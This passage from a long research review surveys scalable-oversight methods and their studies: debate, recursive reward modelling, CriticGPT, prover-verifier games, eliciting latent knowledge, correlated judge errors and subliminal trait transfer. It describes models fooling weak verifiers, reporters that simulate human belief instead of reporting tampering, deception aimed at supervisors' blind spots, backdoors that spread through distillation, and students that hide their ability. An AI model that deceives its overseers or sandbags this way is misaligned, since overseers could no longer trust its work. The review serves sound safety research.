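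The same strategy can defeat a correct argument. If all 100 subclaims are true but Bob gives each a probability of 0.99, the chance that all of them hold is only 37%, assuming they are independent, and Alice gains little by showing that a single estimate should have been 1. Alice therefore needs an argument whose conclusion changes little when the probabilities change slightly, a condition called stability. For example, if each subclaim were that a software test passes, and the conclusion required only 90 of the 100 to pass, a probability of 0.99 for each would make the conclusion almost certain. In practice, Alice would have to supply overlapping evidence instead of an argument that fails if any one step is wrong.

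Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest Alice can win if it has a stable way of dividing the claim into subproblems it can solve. They also prove that an honest Bob can win on average against a dishonest Alice, even if the argument is unstable, using not much more computing power than Alice. Without stability, the method therefore misses some true answers but still guards against false ones. The first version of the proof defined stability incorrectly, and three of the paper's six authors later found and fixed the error.

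The guarantees also assume that the correct answer to a question, whether "yes" or "no", has a proof that an algorithm could check by consulting human judgements, and that those judgements are correct. They therefore don't cover a bias that every judge shares. They further assume that Bob has learned a near-optimal response to Alice, and that Alice has chosen its strategy with that response in mind. Whether ordinary training achieves this is an empirical question. DeepMind's maths experiment doesn't test it, because Bob criticised whole solutions in that experiment and gave no probabilities.

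Irving, now chief scientist of the research organisation Resolution, argued about scalable oversight with Yudkowsky for part of a 90-minute public debate in August 2026. According to *Transcript* (gustaf, 2026), Yudkowsky opened by saying aligning superintelligence is probably beyond current human institutions or anything close to them. The two had agreed to raise or lower a hand to show how much they disagreed on each claim, and Irving indicated strong disagreement.

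## Critics, verifiers and nested reward models

Debate rewards a model for winning, which gives it an incentive to mislead the judge whenever its opponent is right. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger et al., 2018) proposed training assistants to help the judge instead. Its method, recursive reward modelling, starts with ordinary RLHF. When the work becomes too hard for a person to judge alone, models from earlier rounds of training help.

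### Two levels of recursive reward modelling

One of Leike and colleagues' examples is a model that writes fantasy novels. A single judgement would require the user to read a whole book, so the training has two levels:

1. The first model, A₁, reports on pieces of fiction: it summarises the plot, follows how the characters develop and checks the grammar. The user judges these reports, a reward model learns the user's judgements, and A₁ trains against that reward model.
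2. The second model, A₂, writes novels. A₁ reports on them, and the user judges the novels with the help of the reports. A second reward model learns these judgements, and A₂ trains against it.

This works only if A₁'s task is easier than A₂'s. It probably is here, since most educated people could write such a report and few could write a good novel. Leike and colleagues assume that many tasks are easier to evaluate than to do, but they mention yes-or-no questions as an exception. Checking a bare "yes" can take as much work as answering the question. If the model also has to explain its answer, evaluating is usually easier again, because explanations are easier to check than to produce.

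Leike and colleagues describe their method as iterated amplification with reward modelling in place of imitation. Unlike the student in the 2018 amplification experiments, A₂ has no answer to copy, because the user and A₁ judge novels without writing any. A₂ can therefore learn to write things that the user could recognise as good but never produce. Their example is AlphaGo's move 37, which no human would have recommended. The user also doesn't have to know which chapter made a novel succeed, because the reinforcement learning algorithm works that out.

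The drawback is over-optimisation, which Leike and colleagues hope to limit by collecting feedback throughout training. With two levels, A₂ can exploit A₁'s mistakes as well as the reward model's. Suppose 12 of A₂'s first 100 novels have a hole in the plot, and A₁ catches nine but misses three that involve flashbacks. Training removes the kinds of hole that A₁ reports, so A₁ stops reporting holes and the user has less reason to look for those that remain. A similar problem arises if the user forgets to ask about an aspect of the work, such as originality. Leike and colleagues suggest having one model propose a list of things to evaluate and another point out what the list omits. They leave open whether errors grow from one level to the next, and suggest groups of models and deliberate searches for mistakes as possible ways to reduce them.

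### Critics that help people find flaws

The simplest assistant for a judge is a critic that points out flaws. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) trained one to imitate critiques that people had written. It critiqued summaries of one aspect of a text, such as the setting of a story. One summary described a medieval kingdom, and the critique pointed out that the kingdom was in a video game.

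Labellers then looked for flaws in summaries, either alone or with eight of the model's critiques on screen. Some of the summaries came from people who had planted a flaw that was hard to detect.

| | Without critic | With critic |
|---|---|---|
| Model-written summaries in which labellers found a flaw (%) | 54 | 78 |
| Planted flaws found (%) | 27 | 45 |
| Valid critiques per misleading summary | 0.62 | 0.96 |
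| Share of critiques that were valid (%) | 73 | 71 |

The last row bears on the risk that labellers would accept whatever the model suggested. They accepted some bad critiques, but at about the same rate as they wrote bad ones themselves. Across all kinds of summary, they found about 50% more flaws with the model's help, and most of the extra flaws were minor.

Larger models wrote summaries that were harder to fault, but their ability to criticise their own summaries improved faster. Saunders and colleagues also compared how well each model could tell that a summary was flawed with how well it could say what the flaw was. They found no clear sign that the gap between these abilities closed as models grew. A critic may therefore have information about a flaw that its critiques don't give the judge.

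McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, moved from summaries to code and from imitation to RLHF. Their critic, CriticGPT, belonged to the GPT-4 family and trained mostly on bugs that people had inserted:

1. A contractor edits code written by ChatGPT to add a subtle bug, and describes the bug. The contractor also checks that an existing critic misses it in at least one of three attempts.
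2. The contractor ranks three model-written critiques alongside the description, and records whether each critique finds the bug and whether it invents others.
3. A reward model learns to predict the rankings.
4. The critic trains against the reward model.

The inserted bug gives contractors something specific to look for. Without one, they disagreed more about which critique was better, and critics trained only on unmodified code did much worse.

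CriticGPT caught substantially more inserted bugs than contractors did, although the contractors had a median of five years' experience with Python and spent about 50 minutes on each review. Contractors who compared critiques preferred CriticGPT's to those written by humans over 80% of the time on inserted bugs and 63% of the time on bugs that ChatGPT had produced. In one example, a program was supposed to open files only in the folder "/safedir", and checked this by testing whether the path began with those characters. CriticGPT pointed out that another folder whose name began the same way would also pass.

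McAleese and colleagues also ran a version of the critic on ChatGPT training data, most of it not code, that a first rater had marked "flawless". When the critic reported a problem, a second person reviewed the answer with the critique in view. In 24% of these cases, the critique had found something that substantially lowered the rating, so about three quarters of the critic's warnings made no substantial difference. Without critiques, second raters gave similarly low ratings to 6% of "flawless" answers. The two figures are not quite comparable, because the 24% covers only answers the critic had flagged.

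### Invented flaws

Critic models report bugs that don't exist. CriticGPT did this less often than ChatGPT but much more often than people, and McAleese and colleagues describe its rate as still quite high. Contractors who edited CriticGPT's critiques caught about as many bugs as CriticGPT alone and reported fewer false ones, often because they deleted comments.

A critic that lists more problems will usually find more real bugs and invent more false ones. McAleese and colleagues made this adjustable by generating 28 critiques of each piece of code and choosing the one with the highest value of

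$$r + \lambda n$$

where r is the reward model's score, n is the number of passages the critique comments on, and λ is a bonus for length. Suppose one critique has two comments and a score of 1.0, and another has five comments and a score of 0.4. With λ = 0.1 the short one wins by 1.2 to 0.9, and with λ = 0.3 the long one wins by 1.9 to 1.6. Nobody knows which setting would produce the best labels for training. Finding out would take a separate round of data collection and training for each setting, which McAleese and colleagues considered too expensive.

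For the same reason, they never trained a coding model on labels from people who had CriticGPT's help. They assumed that catching more bugs leads to a better student, but acknowledged that this could fail if the critic makes consistent mistakes. In terms of weak-to-strong generalization, a critic might remove many of a person's random errors but add a few systematic ones, and the student would learn the systematic ones.

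The least favourable result came from competition problems. Contractors had 20 minutes to choose between a right and a wrong solution without running the code, and critiques did not help them significantly. The researchers had sampled many solutions from ChatGPT to find wrong ones that would challenge people, whereas the critic got one attempt at each. Reinforcement learning also searches through many outputs for ones that pass inspection, so this test may be closer to actual training than the tests CriticGPT did well on.

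OpenAI has since built a code reviewer for everyday use, which Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, describe. CriticGPT saw one short piece of code, but this reviewer can search the whole codebase and run programs. In tests with GPT-5, such access led to more serious bugs found and fewer false alarms. The team also deliberately gave up some real findings to reduce false alarms further, because programmers ignore a tool that wastes their time. A comment is worth making if this quantity is positive:

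$$P(\text{right}) \times \text{saving} - \text{cost of checking} - P(\text{wrong}) \times \text{cost of a false alarm}$$

If catching a real bug saves an hour, checking a critic's comment takes 5 minutes, and a false alarm wastes another 20, then a comment with a 50% chance of being right saves 15 minutes on average. One with a 25% chance wastes 5 minutes.

By October 2025 the reviewer was handling over 100,000 proposed code changes a day from outside OpenAI. Within the company, programmers changed their code in response to 52.7% of its comments. That rate is a rough guide to how often the comments are right, but it doesn't measure how many bugs the reviewer misses.

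Trębacz and colleagues think a critic that supplies a training signal should be over-sensitive, unlike one that reviews code for people. False alarms do little harm during training, but a missed bug rewards the student for a mistake. The researchers warn against using one model for both jobs, since a student trained to satisfy an over-sensitive critic may write cautious, stylised code that is harder to review.

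The reviewer is the same underlying model that writes the code. So far the reviewer has remained similarly useful on model-written and human-written code, with 46% of its comments on model-written changes leading to an edit, compared with 53% on human-written ones. But when the researchers gave it less computation, its ability to find known bugs fell faster on model-written code.

### Process supervision

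A critique can identify the line where a solution goes wrong. Process supervision does this by grading every step, whereas outcome supervision grades only the final answer. For example, a problem might say that three boxes hold four pens each and half the pens are red, then ask how many are red. If a student writes that 3 × 4 is 14 and that half of 14 is 6, outcome supervision rewards the solution because the final answer is right, while process supervision marks both steps wrong.

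A reward model for steps estimates the probability p_t that each step t is correct, given the steps before it. One way to score a whole solution with T steps is to multiply them:

$$\text{score} = p_1 \times p_2 \times \cdots \times p_T$$

If three steps score 0.99 and one scores 0.2, multiplying them gives the answer a score of 0.19, and the 0.2 shows which step is the problem. Scoring each step gives a denser signal than a single reward for the whole answer, though a less dense one than on-policy distillation.

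Step-by-step grading suits a supervisor who can follow each step of an argument but could not have found the argument. For example, Sun and colleagues trained a reward model on easier maths problems, then used it to help choose among solutions to harder ones. But the supervisor has to be very reliable. If it wrongly rejects 2% of correct steps, independently of each other, a correct 20-step solution has only a 67% chance of having every step accepted. A supervisor may also reject steps because they are unfamiliar. The student would then learn to solve problems in the supervisor's way, even without demonstrations.

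Human grades for every step are expensive. It is cheaper to score a step by having a model finish the solution from there many times and counting how often it reaches the right answer. This requires a known answer, and it measures how promising a step is rather than whether it is correct, since a capable model can recover from a mistake.

### Prover-verifier games

Process supervision assumes that the steps are clear enough to grade. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (2024), Kirchner, Chen and colleagues found that reinforcement learning can make the steps less clear. They trained a GPT-4-family model on school maths problems, rewarding only correct final answers. Its accuracy rose, but its solutions grew longer and eventually became largely unintelligible. According to OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024), people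 with limited time made nearly twice as many errors when checking these solutions as when checking those of less optimised models.

Their remedy trains the strong model, called the prover, to write solutions that a much smaller model, the verifier, can check. The problems all have known answers, and the researchers use half of them to train each model:

1. Collect equal numbers of right and wrong solutions from the prover, and train the verifier to score the right ones higher.
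2. Give the prover one of two roles at random. The helpful prover should write correct solutions that convince the verifier, and the sneaky prover should write incorrect ones that do.
3. Train the prover in both roles by reinforcement learning.
4. Add the new solutions to the verifier's training data, return both models to their starting parameters, and repeat.

If v is the verifier's score for a solution minus the average score for that batch, the reward is

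$$R = \begin{cases} v & \text{if } v > 0 \text{ and the solution suits the role} \\ -v & \text{if } v > 0 \text{ and it does not} \\ -1 & \text{if } v \le 0 \end{cases}$$

The helpful prover is meant to write correct solutions and the sneaky prover incorrect ones. For the helpful prover, a correct solution that scores 0.8 above average gets a reward of 0.8, and an incorrect one with the same score gets −0.8. A correct solution that scores below average gets −1, so the prover isn't rewarded for correct solutions that the verifier cannot follow.

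The sneaky prover's mistakes became subtler over the rounds. In one problem, Aliya is three, Shawna is three times as old as Aliya, and Shawna's father is five times as old as Shawna. An early sneaky solution gave 5 × 9 as 36. A later one made Shawna five times as old as Aliya but had no arithmetic errors, so the father's age came out as 75 instead of 45.

The verifier also became harder to fool. The researchers trained new provers only to attack it, and these needed more and more training to succeed. After the first round, none succeeded within 8,000 training steps when the verifier had a hundredth of the prover's pretraining compute.

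The training also helped human judges, although none took part in it. Given 45 seconds per solution, they judged the helpful prover's solutions faster and more accurately in later rounds. By the end, these solutions were as easy to check as the original model's and much more often correct. A simpler version, which rewarded the prover only for convincing the verifier and retrained the verifier whenever accuracy collapsed, produced no significant improvement for human judges.

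Training went well when the verifier had between about a thousandth and a sixtieth of the prover's compute. When it had only a ten-thousandth, training was unstable and produced weak provers. When the verifier was as large as the prover, the solutions were accurate but hard to read. Kirchner and colleagues suspect that a sneaky prover can predict the mistakes of a verifier much like itself, which keeps the verifier from becoming robust.

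### The cost in accuracy

Kirchner and colleagues use the term "legibility tax" for the accuracy a model loses when it is trained to be readable. Their method improved accuracy about half as much as training for correctness alone. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) reports the final accuracies as 60% for Kirchner and colleagues' method and 80% for training for correctness alone.

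One likely cause is that the model has to use the same text both to work out its answer and to explain it. Kirchner and colleagues suggested separating the two, and Kim and Lee tried it. They first train a solver only for correct answers. A second model, the translator, then rewrites each solution for the verifier and loses reward if it changes the answer. When the solver's answer is wrong, the translator also loses reward for making it convincing. A sneaky translator argues for wrong answers, as in the original game.

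With a 7-billion-parameter solver and translator and a 1.5-billion-parameter verifier, the solver scored 57.0% and the translated solutions 56.9%. Kim and Lee's own version of the ordinary game scored 22.3%. Translation therefore nearly eliminates the loss of accuracy, but Kim and Lee did not test whether people found the translations easier to check. A translation can help someone decide whether the answer is right, but it doesn't show how the solver reached that answer, so it can't help them judge whether the solver's reasoning was sound or its aims were acceptable.

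Both versions of the game need known correct answers to train the verifier and determine the prover's reward. A supervisor who has those answers could train for correctness directly, so the game's purpose is to make the student's work checkable. The hope is that a student that has learned to write clearly about school maths will also write clearly about questions nobody can answer. Kirchner and colleagues used only one kind of problem and did not test this.

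### A weak critic for a strong student

The critics described so far were roughly as capable as the models they criticised. *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (Jin, Li and colleagues, 2026) instead uses a weaker model to criticise a stronger one, on the reasoning that giving a useful comment takes less skill than giving a correct label. A model that cannot solve a problem may still notice that a solution skips a case, and the stronger model can then work it out.

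In the first test, which involved no training, the strong model answered, the weak model criticised the answer, and the strong model revised it. With a 3.8-billion-parameter critic, the 14-billion-parameter model Phi-4 rose from 61.6% to 72.1% on IFEval, which tests instructions that a program can check, such as length limits. On GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions, it rose only from 50.5% to 52.0%.

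On-policy critique distillation trains the student to do as well without the critique:

1. The student writes eight answers to each question.
2. The weak model criticises each answer.
3. The student revises each answer with the critique in view.
4. The researchers keep a critique only if the revised answer is correct and the critique passes a separate check for relevance and usefulness.
5. The student trains to match the probabilities it would have given with the critique in view.
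6. The updated student writes new answers, and the process repeats.

For a question x, an original answer y and a critique f, the loss is

$$L = \sum_t \text{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t}) \,\|\, \bar{\pi}(\cdot \mid x, f, y_{<t})\big)$$

averaged over the critiques that were kept. Here π gives the student's probabilities for the next token, and y with the subscript <t is the part of the answer before token t. The bar means that training treats the second set of probabilities as fixed. The student's own distribution comes first, so this is the reverse KL.

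Suppose that at one point in its answer, the student gives "therefore" a probability of 0.6 and "unless" 0.4. When it also sees a critique that mentions a missing exception, it gives them 0.2 and 0.8. The KL at this token is 0.38, and training moves the first pair of probabilities towards the second. This happens at every token of the original answer. The student never trains on the revised answer, which is used only to test the critique.

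This is self-distillation with extra information on one side. The weak model's own probabilities don't appear in the loss, so matching the target perfectly would not make the student a copy of its supervisor. If a critique doesn't change the student's probabilities, the KL is zero and the student learns nothing. A critic that always overlooks one kind of error therefore does less harm than a labeller that always gets those questions wrong. A misleading critique can still pull the target in the wrong direction, which is why step 4 matters.

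Jin and colleagues used Phi-4 again for IFEval. For GPQA, they trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model with a 1.7-billion-parameter critic on 129 science questions and tested it on 121 others. The scores are averages over eight answers to each question:

| Accuracy (%) | Before training | Best during training | End of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | 61.60 | 68.74 | 68.69 |
| GPQA | 38.22 | 42.67 | 39.26 |

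The IFEval gain lasted, but about three quarters of the GPQA gain had disappeared by the last of ten epochs (passes through the training questions). Even at its best epoch, the GPQA student answered between five and six more questions correctly out of 121, and choosing that epoch by its score on the test questions probably overstates the gain. Training loss fell on IFEval but rose from 4.1 to 16.1 on GPQA, so the GPQA student may not have been learning from the critiques at all.

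The larger problem for weak supervision is the filter. Step 4 checks the revised answer against the correct one, which a real weak supervisor would not have. Without that answer, only the check for relevance and usefulness would remain, and Jin and colleagues did not test how well that works alone. The filter is also a form of supervision itself, since training uses it to determine which revisions succeeded.

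It is also unclear how much the critiques themselves contribute, because Jin and colleagues report no comparison runs for the training. Their test without training suggests that some of the benefit comes simply from a second attempt. They picked critiques that had turned a right answer into a wrong one, wherever such critiques existed, and reused them on other answers. The IFEval score still rose from 61.6% to 68.3%. Training the same student on revisions it made without critiques, filtered the same way, would show what the weak critic adds.

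## Does the student learn the task or learn the supervisor?

The student is trained on questions the supervisor can judge, but people want to use it on questions the supervisor cannot judge. If the supervisor is right about every training question, a student that has learned to answer correctly has the same training loss as one that has learned to answer as the supervisor would. The two students give different answers only on questions the supervisor would get wrong, which is where a more capable model would be most useful.

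### The human simulator

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) explores the problem with a thought experiment. An AI system controls a vault that holds a diamond. It predicts what the camera will show after each possible sequence of actions, and people choose the sequence whose predicted video looks best. Some sequences keep the diamond safe, but others end with a fake on the pedestal or a tampered camera, and the video looks just as good. The system must represent the tampering somewhere in its computation, because otherwise it could not predict what the camera would show.

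People could therefore add a "reporter", an extra part of the network that answers questions such as "Is the diamond in the room?" from the system's internal state. They would train it on scenarios simple enough for them to be sure of the answers. At least two kinds of reporter would do perfectly in this training:

- A direct translator finds where the system represents the diamond and puts that into words.
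- A human simulator works out what a person would conclude from the video and the actions, and gives that as its answer.

If a thief takes the diamond and leaves no visible trace, the direct translator answers "no" and the human simulator answers "yes".

Labelling mistakes favour the human simulator, because it can predict them. Suppose each reporter gives its chosen answer a probability of 95%. In EleutherAI's Bayesian terms, each mistake that the simulator predicts multiplies its odds against the translator by 0.95/0.05, or 19. Even if the translator started with a million-to-one advantage, five such mistakes would cancel it. Real training isn't exact Bayesian updating, but the calculation shows why a few systematic mistakes could matter.

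### What would make training prefer the truth

One possibility is to find training data on which the two reporters disagree. For example, a person could operate the vault, tamper with it in a way that observers would miss, and then label the result correctly. A reporter that simulates an observer would get this wrong, but one that simulates a more careful person, who checks for every trick a human could think of, would get it right. Debate, amplification or recursive reward modelling could help people label harder cases. Christiano and his co-authors argue that even if these methods work perfectly, the system may have learned things that people and their assistants could not work out with reasonable resources. The reporter could then simulate a person with the best available assistance and still miss the tampering.

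Alternatively, training could favour the translator even when both reporters fit the data. Christiano and colleagues consider several reasons why it might, and look for a case where each reason would fail. The last row of the table comes from a follow-up, the Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results*.

| Why training might favour the translator | When this would fail |
|---|---|
| It only has to locate a few concepts, while the simulator needs a model of human reasoning | The system represents the world so differently from people that translation is the more complicated task |
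| It can reuse reasoning the system has already done | The system is so large that simulating a person takes less computation |
| It can answer before the system has predicted the whole video | A thief disables the camera first, so what people will believe is settled before the theft |
| Its answers to similar scenarios are consistent | The simulator learns to pass the consistency checks |
| Its answers vary more with the system's internal state | The simulator uses that state as a random number to choose among things a person might believe |

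These are worst-case arguments, in which a method fails if it has one plausible counterexample, however unlikely. The table therefore doesn't show that ordinary training would produce a human simulator. Christiano put the chance that a worst-case solution exists at about 50%. In practice, pretraining may make the truth much easier to learn than a supervisor's opinion, but only experiments can show whether it does.

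### Whether students copy mistakes

Burns and colleagues tested how much a student's accuracy depends on whether it can imitate the supervisor's errors. The supervisor and student were both linear classifiers trained on a language model's internal representations of science questions. The supervisor used only some of the features and the student used all of them, so the student could reproduce the supervisor exactly. The student was barely more accurate than the supervisor, and agreed with it much more often than the supervisor was right. When the researchers replaced the supervisor's errors with the same number of random ones, the student became far more accurate than its labels.

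They also added random errors to the labels of a supervisor that the student could imitate. The student filtered out the random errors but kept the supervisor's own mistakes, so it ended up about as accurate as the supervisor had been before the random errors were added.

Real language models showed signs of the same effect. When a much weaker model supervised a reward model, the student's accuracy often rose and then fell before the student had seen any example twice. It can't have been memorising individual labels, so it was probably learning the supervisor's pattern of errors. On the language tasks, stopping at peak accuracy would have raised PGR by 0.15 compared with the end of training, but finding that peak requires correct labels.

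Larger students copied fewer of the supervisor's mistakes than smaller ones, even though they had more capacity to copy them. The confidence loss reduced copying further, and in a few cases the student's answers matched the correct answers more often than they matched its training labels. These results may not hold for human supervisors, whose mistakes are probably easier to imitate.

The most direct check is to give the student questions with known answers that the supervisor gets wrong. If the student has learned the task rather than the supervisor, it will get many of them right instead of repeating the supervisor's mistakes. If it copied none of the supervisor's errors on 100 such questions, we could be 95% confident that it would copy them on less than 3% of questions of that kind. But the test only uses questions that someone can already answer, so it can't rule out a student that answers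 as the best-informed person would.

### Errors in the supervisor's blind spots

A student's errors are hardest to catch when the student is confident and the supervisor is unsure. In *Super(ficial)-alignment*, Yang, Shen and colleagues (2024) tested whether a second training objective shifts errors toward these cases.

A small model learned from 4,000 correctly labelled comparisons which of two responses was more harmless, then labelled another 4,000 for a stronger student. One copy of the student trained only on these labels. Another also had a conflicting objective, which was either a direct reward for predicting the harmful response or 4,000 examples about helpfulness. Yang and colleagues then looked at the test questions that the first copy got right and the second got wrong. Their "deception score" is

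$$\text{DS} = \frac{\text{lost answers that the student knows and the supervisor does not}}{\text{all lost answers}}$$

A model counts as knowing an answer if, after training on correct labels, it gives that answer a probability of at least 75%. For reward models, the scores were mostly around 0.2 or higher, and some exceeded 0.5 with the weakest supervisor. The scores rose as the gap between supervisor and student widened.

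The word "deception" suggests intent, but with the direct reward, the loss itself explains part of the pattern. Let w be the supervisor's probability that the harmless response is better, and s the student's. The extra reward applies only while s is below 0.5, where the loss is

$$\text{CE}(w, s) + 0.5\,\text{CE}(0, s)$$

This is lowest at s = w/1.5, which is below 0.5 only if w is below 0.75. If w is 0.6, the student can settle at 0.4 and keep preferring the harmful response. If w is 0.9, training moves the student past 0.5, so it prefers the harmless response. The conflicting reward can therefore keep the student on the harmful response only where the supervisor gives the right answer less than 75% probability. The study uses the same threshold to define what the supervisor doesn't know, so the student can show this pattern without any idea of what its supervisor knows.

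This can't be the whole explanation, because the pattern also appeared with the helpfulness examples, and when supervisors gave only their choices without probabilities. Some of the increase with stronger students is expected, since they can answer more questions that the supervisor can't. Yang and colleagues found that the score grew faster than the share of such questions, especially with the direct reward, and concluded that stronger students are more prone to deceive. But a student that simply gives way wherever its labels are least reliable might produce similar results.

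Training only on labels that were both correct and confident did not lower the score. Bootstrapping through a model of intermediate size lowered it, probably because that model could answer some questions the first supervisor couldn't, but much of the problem remained. Another precaution would be to train the student several times and look for questions on which the supervisor has low confidence and the resulting students give conflicting answers with high confidence. This would miss any mistake that all the students share.

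### Errors that models have in common

A supervisor can't correct a student's mistake if it makes the same one. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong. Among 71 models on one leaderboard, this happened about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. Among 349 models on another, the figures were 42% and 13%.

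Models from the same company or with the same architecture agreed more on wrong answers. So did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also found that more capable models make more similar mistakes. But even unrelated models would agree more often than if they guessed at random, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others. Some of the shared "errors" of strong models may also be mistakes in the answer key.

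Kim and colleagues then used one model's answers to grade the other models. This judge accepted any wrong answer that matched its own, so it overrated weaker models, especially those related to it. It also underrated stronger models, because it marked their correct answers wrong where its own were mistaken. A weak supervisor may likewise penalise a strong student for the improvements that people hope to see.

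Using supervisors from different model families should help, but it doesn't guarantee that they will make different errors. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found correlated errors even between language models and another kind of judge. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) recommends measuring how judges' errors vary together on the outputs that an optimised student can reach, instead of assuming that judges from different companies fail independently.

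Low correlation isn't enough either, as *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) points out. If two supervisors each have an error rate e, and the correlation between their errors is ρ, then

$$P(\text{both wrong}) = e^2 + \rho\,e(1-e)$$

Replacing a good supervisor with a less similar but weaker one can increase the number of shared errors. For example, two supervisors with a 10% error rate and a correlation of 0.5 between their errors are both wrong on 5.5% of questions, while two with a 30% error rate and uncorrelated errors are both wrong on 9%. Checking for contradictions won't reveal errors that are consistent with each other. Kim and colleagues recommend using correct answers to measure each judge's errors on each model.

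### Traits that pass through unrelated data

A supervisor can also pass on traits that have nothing to do with the task. Cloud and colleagues discovered this in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, describe the main experiment:

1. Tell a model that it loves owls, and have it continue sequences of numbers.
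2. Filter out anything that refers to owls.
3. Fine-tune another copy of the original model on the numbers, without telling it anything about owls.
4. Ask this student for its favourite animal.

The student developed a preference for owls. Similar transfer occurred through computer code and written reasoning.

Cloud and colleagues' explanation depends on supervisor and student starting from the same parameters, and a simplified calculation shows why. Suppose the supervisor has since moved away from the shared starting point by a small amount Δ. Let the matrix J describe how the outputs on the training data change with the parameters, so the two models' outputs differ by about JΔ. If the student minimises the squared difference with a step of size η, it moves by ηJᵀJΔ, and

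$$\Delta \cdot (\eta J^\top J \Delta) = \eta\,\|J\Delta\|^2 \ge 0$$

The student's first step therefore never points away from the supervisor's change, whatever the data are about. This is not guaranteed for a student that starts with different parameters.

Blank and colleagues traced the effect to a single direction in the model's internal activity. The instruction to love an animal shifts the supervisor's activity in that direction, which slightly changes the numbers it writes, and the student learns a similar shift in order to predict them. Removing the direction while the supervisor wrote its numbers eliminated nearly all the transfer. The direction taken from one model didn't help predict another model's numbers, which would explain why transfer between different models is so much weaker.

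Researchers disagree about how robust the effect is. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) found that it disappeared when they fine-tuned all of a model's parameters instead of a small added set (a technique called LoRA). It also depended on the prompt. One student mentioned wolves in 50% of its answers when tested with the same system prompt as in training, but only 13% with no system prompt, close to its original 9%.

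Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, did find transfer with full fine-tuning in a small model, and also between different models. They trained many students on numbers from supervisors with a favourite animal, and counted how many gave that animal a higher probability than any student in the control group did:

| Supervisor and student | Students above every control (%) | Median increase among them (points) |
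|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97 | 35.3 |
| Same starting parameters, different order of pretraining data | 47 | 6.0 |
| Different starting parameters and order | 19 | 0.8 |
| Different sizes | 18 | 1.9 |
| Different architectures | 14 | 2.5 |

A shared starting point is therefore not necessary for transfer, but it makes a very large difference. The strongest transfer between Pythia models often came after long training that also made the student worse at ordinary language.

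On-policy distillation transferred the preference more easily, in 26 of 30 pairs of different models. The preference transferred from the smallest supervisor, with 160 million parameters, to every larger model in its family up to 2.8 billion. This is easier to explain than transfer through numbers, because the supervisor's probabilities cover every possible next token, including the names of animals. In a related test, Tang and colleagues removed those names from the loss, and almost nothing transferred from the smallest model to the next size up.

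### Whether a judge can pass on a trait

A supervisor that only judges the student's work provides much less information, but it can still pass on some traits. In *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels* (Magistrali, Berdoz and colleagues, 2026), the student wrote the number sequences itself, and a copy of the same model that had been told to love an animal labelled them. Each label showed which sequence the instruction had made more probable. Training on these labels increased the student's preference for the animal, and training on reversed labels reduced it, although the results varied between animals.

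In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, Kim and Choi (2026) found a similar effect when the student received only a judge's scores for its invented words or numbers. They detected transfer in 17 of 46 usable combinations of student, judge, text and animals. The effects typically changed the relative probability of two animals' names by only several percent, often too little to change the student's choices. They detected no transfer when the judge came from a different model family. In another test, judges that favored rude, harsh or persuasive answers did influence how the student answered. Both studies based their scores on how probable the judge found a text, so a judge that grades quality might pass on less.

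These results matter most for methods in which copies of the student help to supervise it, such as iterated amplification, because the copies start from the same parameters and share many errors. A small and a large model from the same family cannot start from identical parameters, so the risk of hidden transfer should be lower. They may still share mistakes because their pretraining data is similar. Choosing a supervisor from another family reduces hidden transfer more reliably than it reduces shared errors. Even then, ordinary text may transmit more than numbers do. *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026) cites evidence that text can transmit traits between different architectures.

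Most of these experiments deliberately gave the supervisor a harmless preference, so they don't show that a real supervisor would pass on a dangerous goal. But *Beyond Owls* (2026) found that abilities and backdoors (hidden behaviours that a particular input triggers) can also pass to the student through unrelated data, so filtering the data for suspicious content is not enough. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) presents a way to identify and prevent the transfer, and *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift* (2026) suppresses it by limiting how far the student's internal activity can move in the direction of the trait. Both report that the student still learned its task.

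### A student that does not show what it can do

All these tests assume that a student shows its full ability. It might not, either because weak labels have taught it to answer at the supervisor's level or because it is pursuing a goal of its own. This would distort PGR as well. Suppose the supervisor scores 60%, the weakly supervised student 72%, and the same model trained on correct labels 75%. PGR is then 0.8. If the model could have scored 90%, the true figure would be 0.4.

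Christiano and colleagues expect methods that favour the direct translator to also help with deceptive alignment, where a model behaves well only to get through training. Solving either problem requires a training method that selects an honest model over another model with the same loss.

If a student may be holding back on tasks with known answers, the best response is to train it on those answers, because holding back then raises its loss. If its score jumps after a little of this training, it probably had the ability already. Doing well on these tasks is weaker evidence of how it will do on tasks without known answers, especially if it can tell the two kinds apart. Mixing both kinds together in the same format makes them harder to distinguish.

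## How complete training setups are put together

A working pipeline usually combines several of these methods. RLHF, for example, starts with imitation and then trains the model against a reward model. The table compares the choices involved and includes three setups in which a model's judgements replace much of the human labelling. In Constitutional AI, a model judges responses by written principles. In self-rewarding training, the student scores its own answers. In rubric grading, a model scores each output against a checklist specific to that question.

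| Method | Supervisor's output | Supervisor during training | Student's data | Loss | Where human judgement enters | Extra computation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak-to-strong training | Labels | Frozen | Fixed | Copies | Correct labels for the supervisor's own training | One labelling pass |
| On-policy distillation | Next-token probabilities | Frozen | On-policy | Copies | The supervisor's own training | Supervisor reads every output |
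| Iterated amplification | Answers | Improves with the student | Regenerated throughout | Copies | Splitting questions and combining replies | Several model calls per answer |
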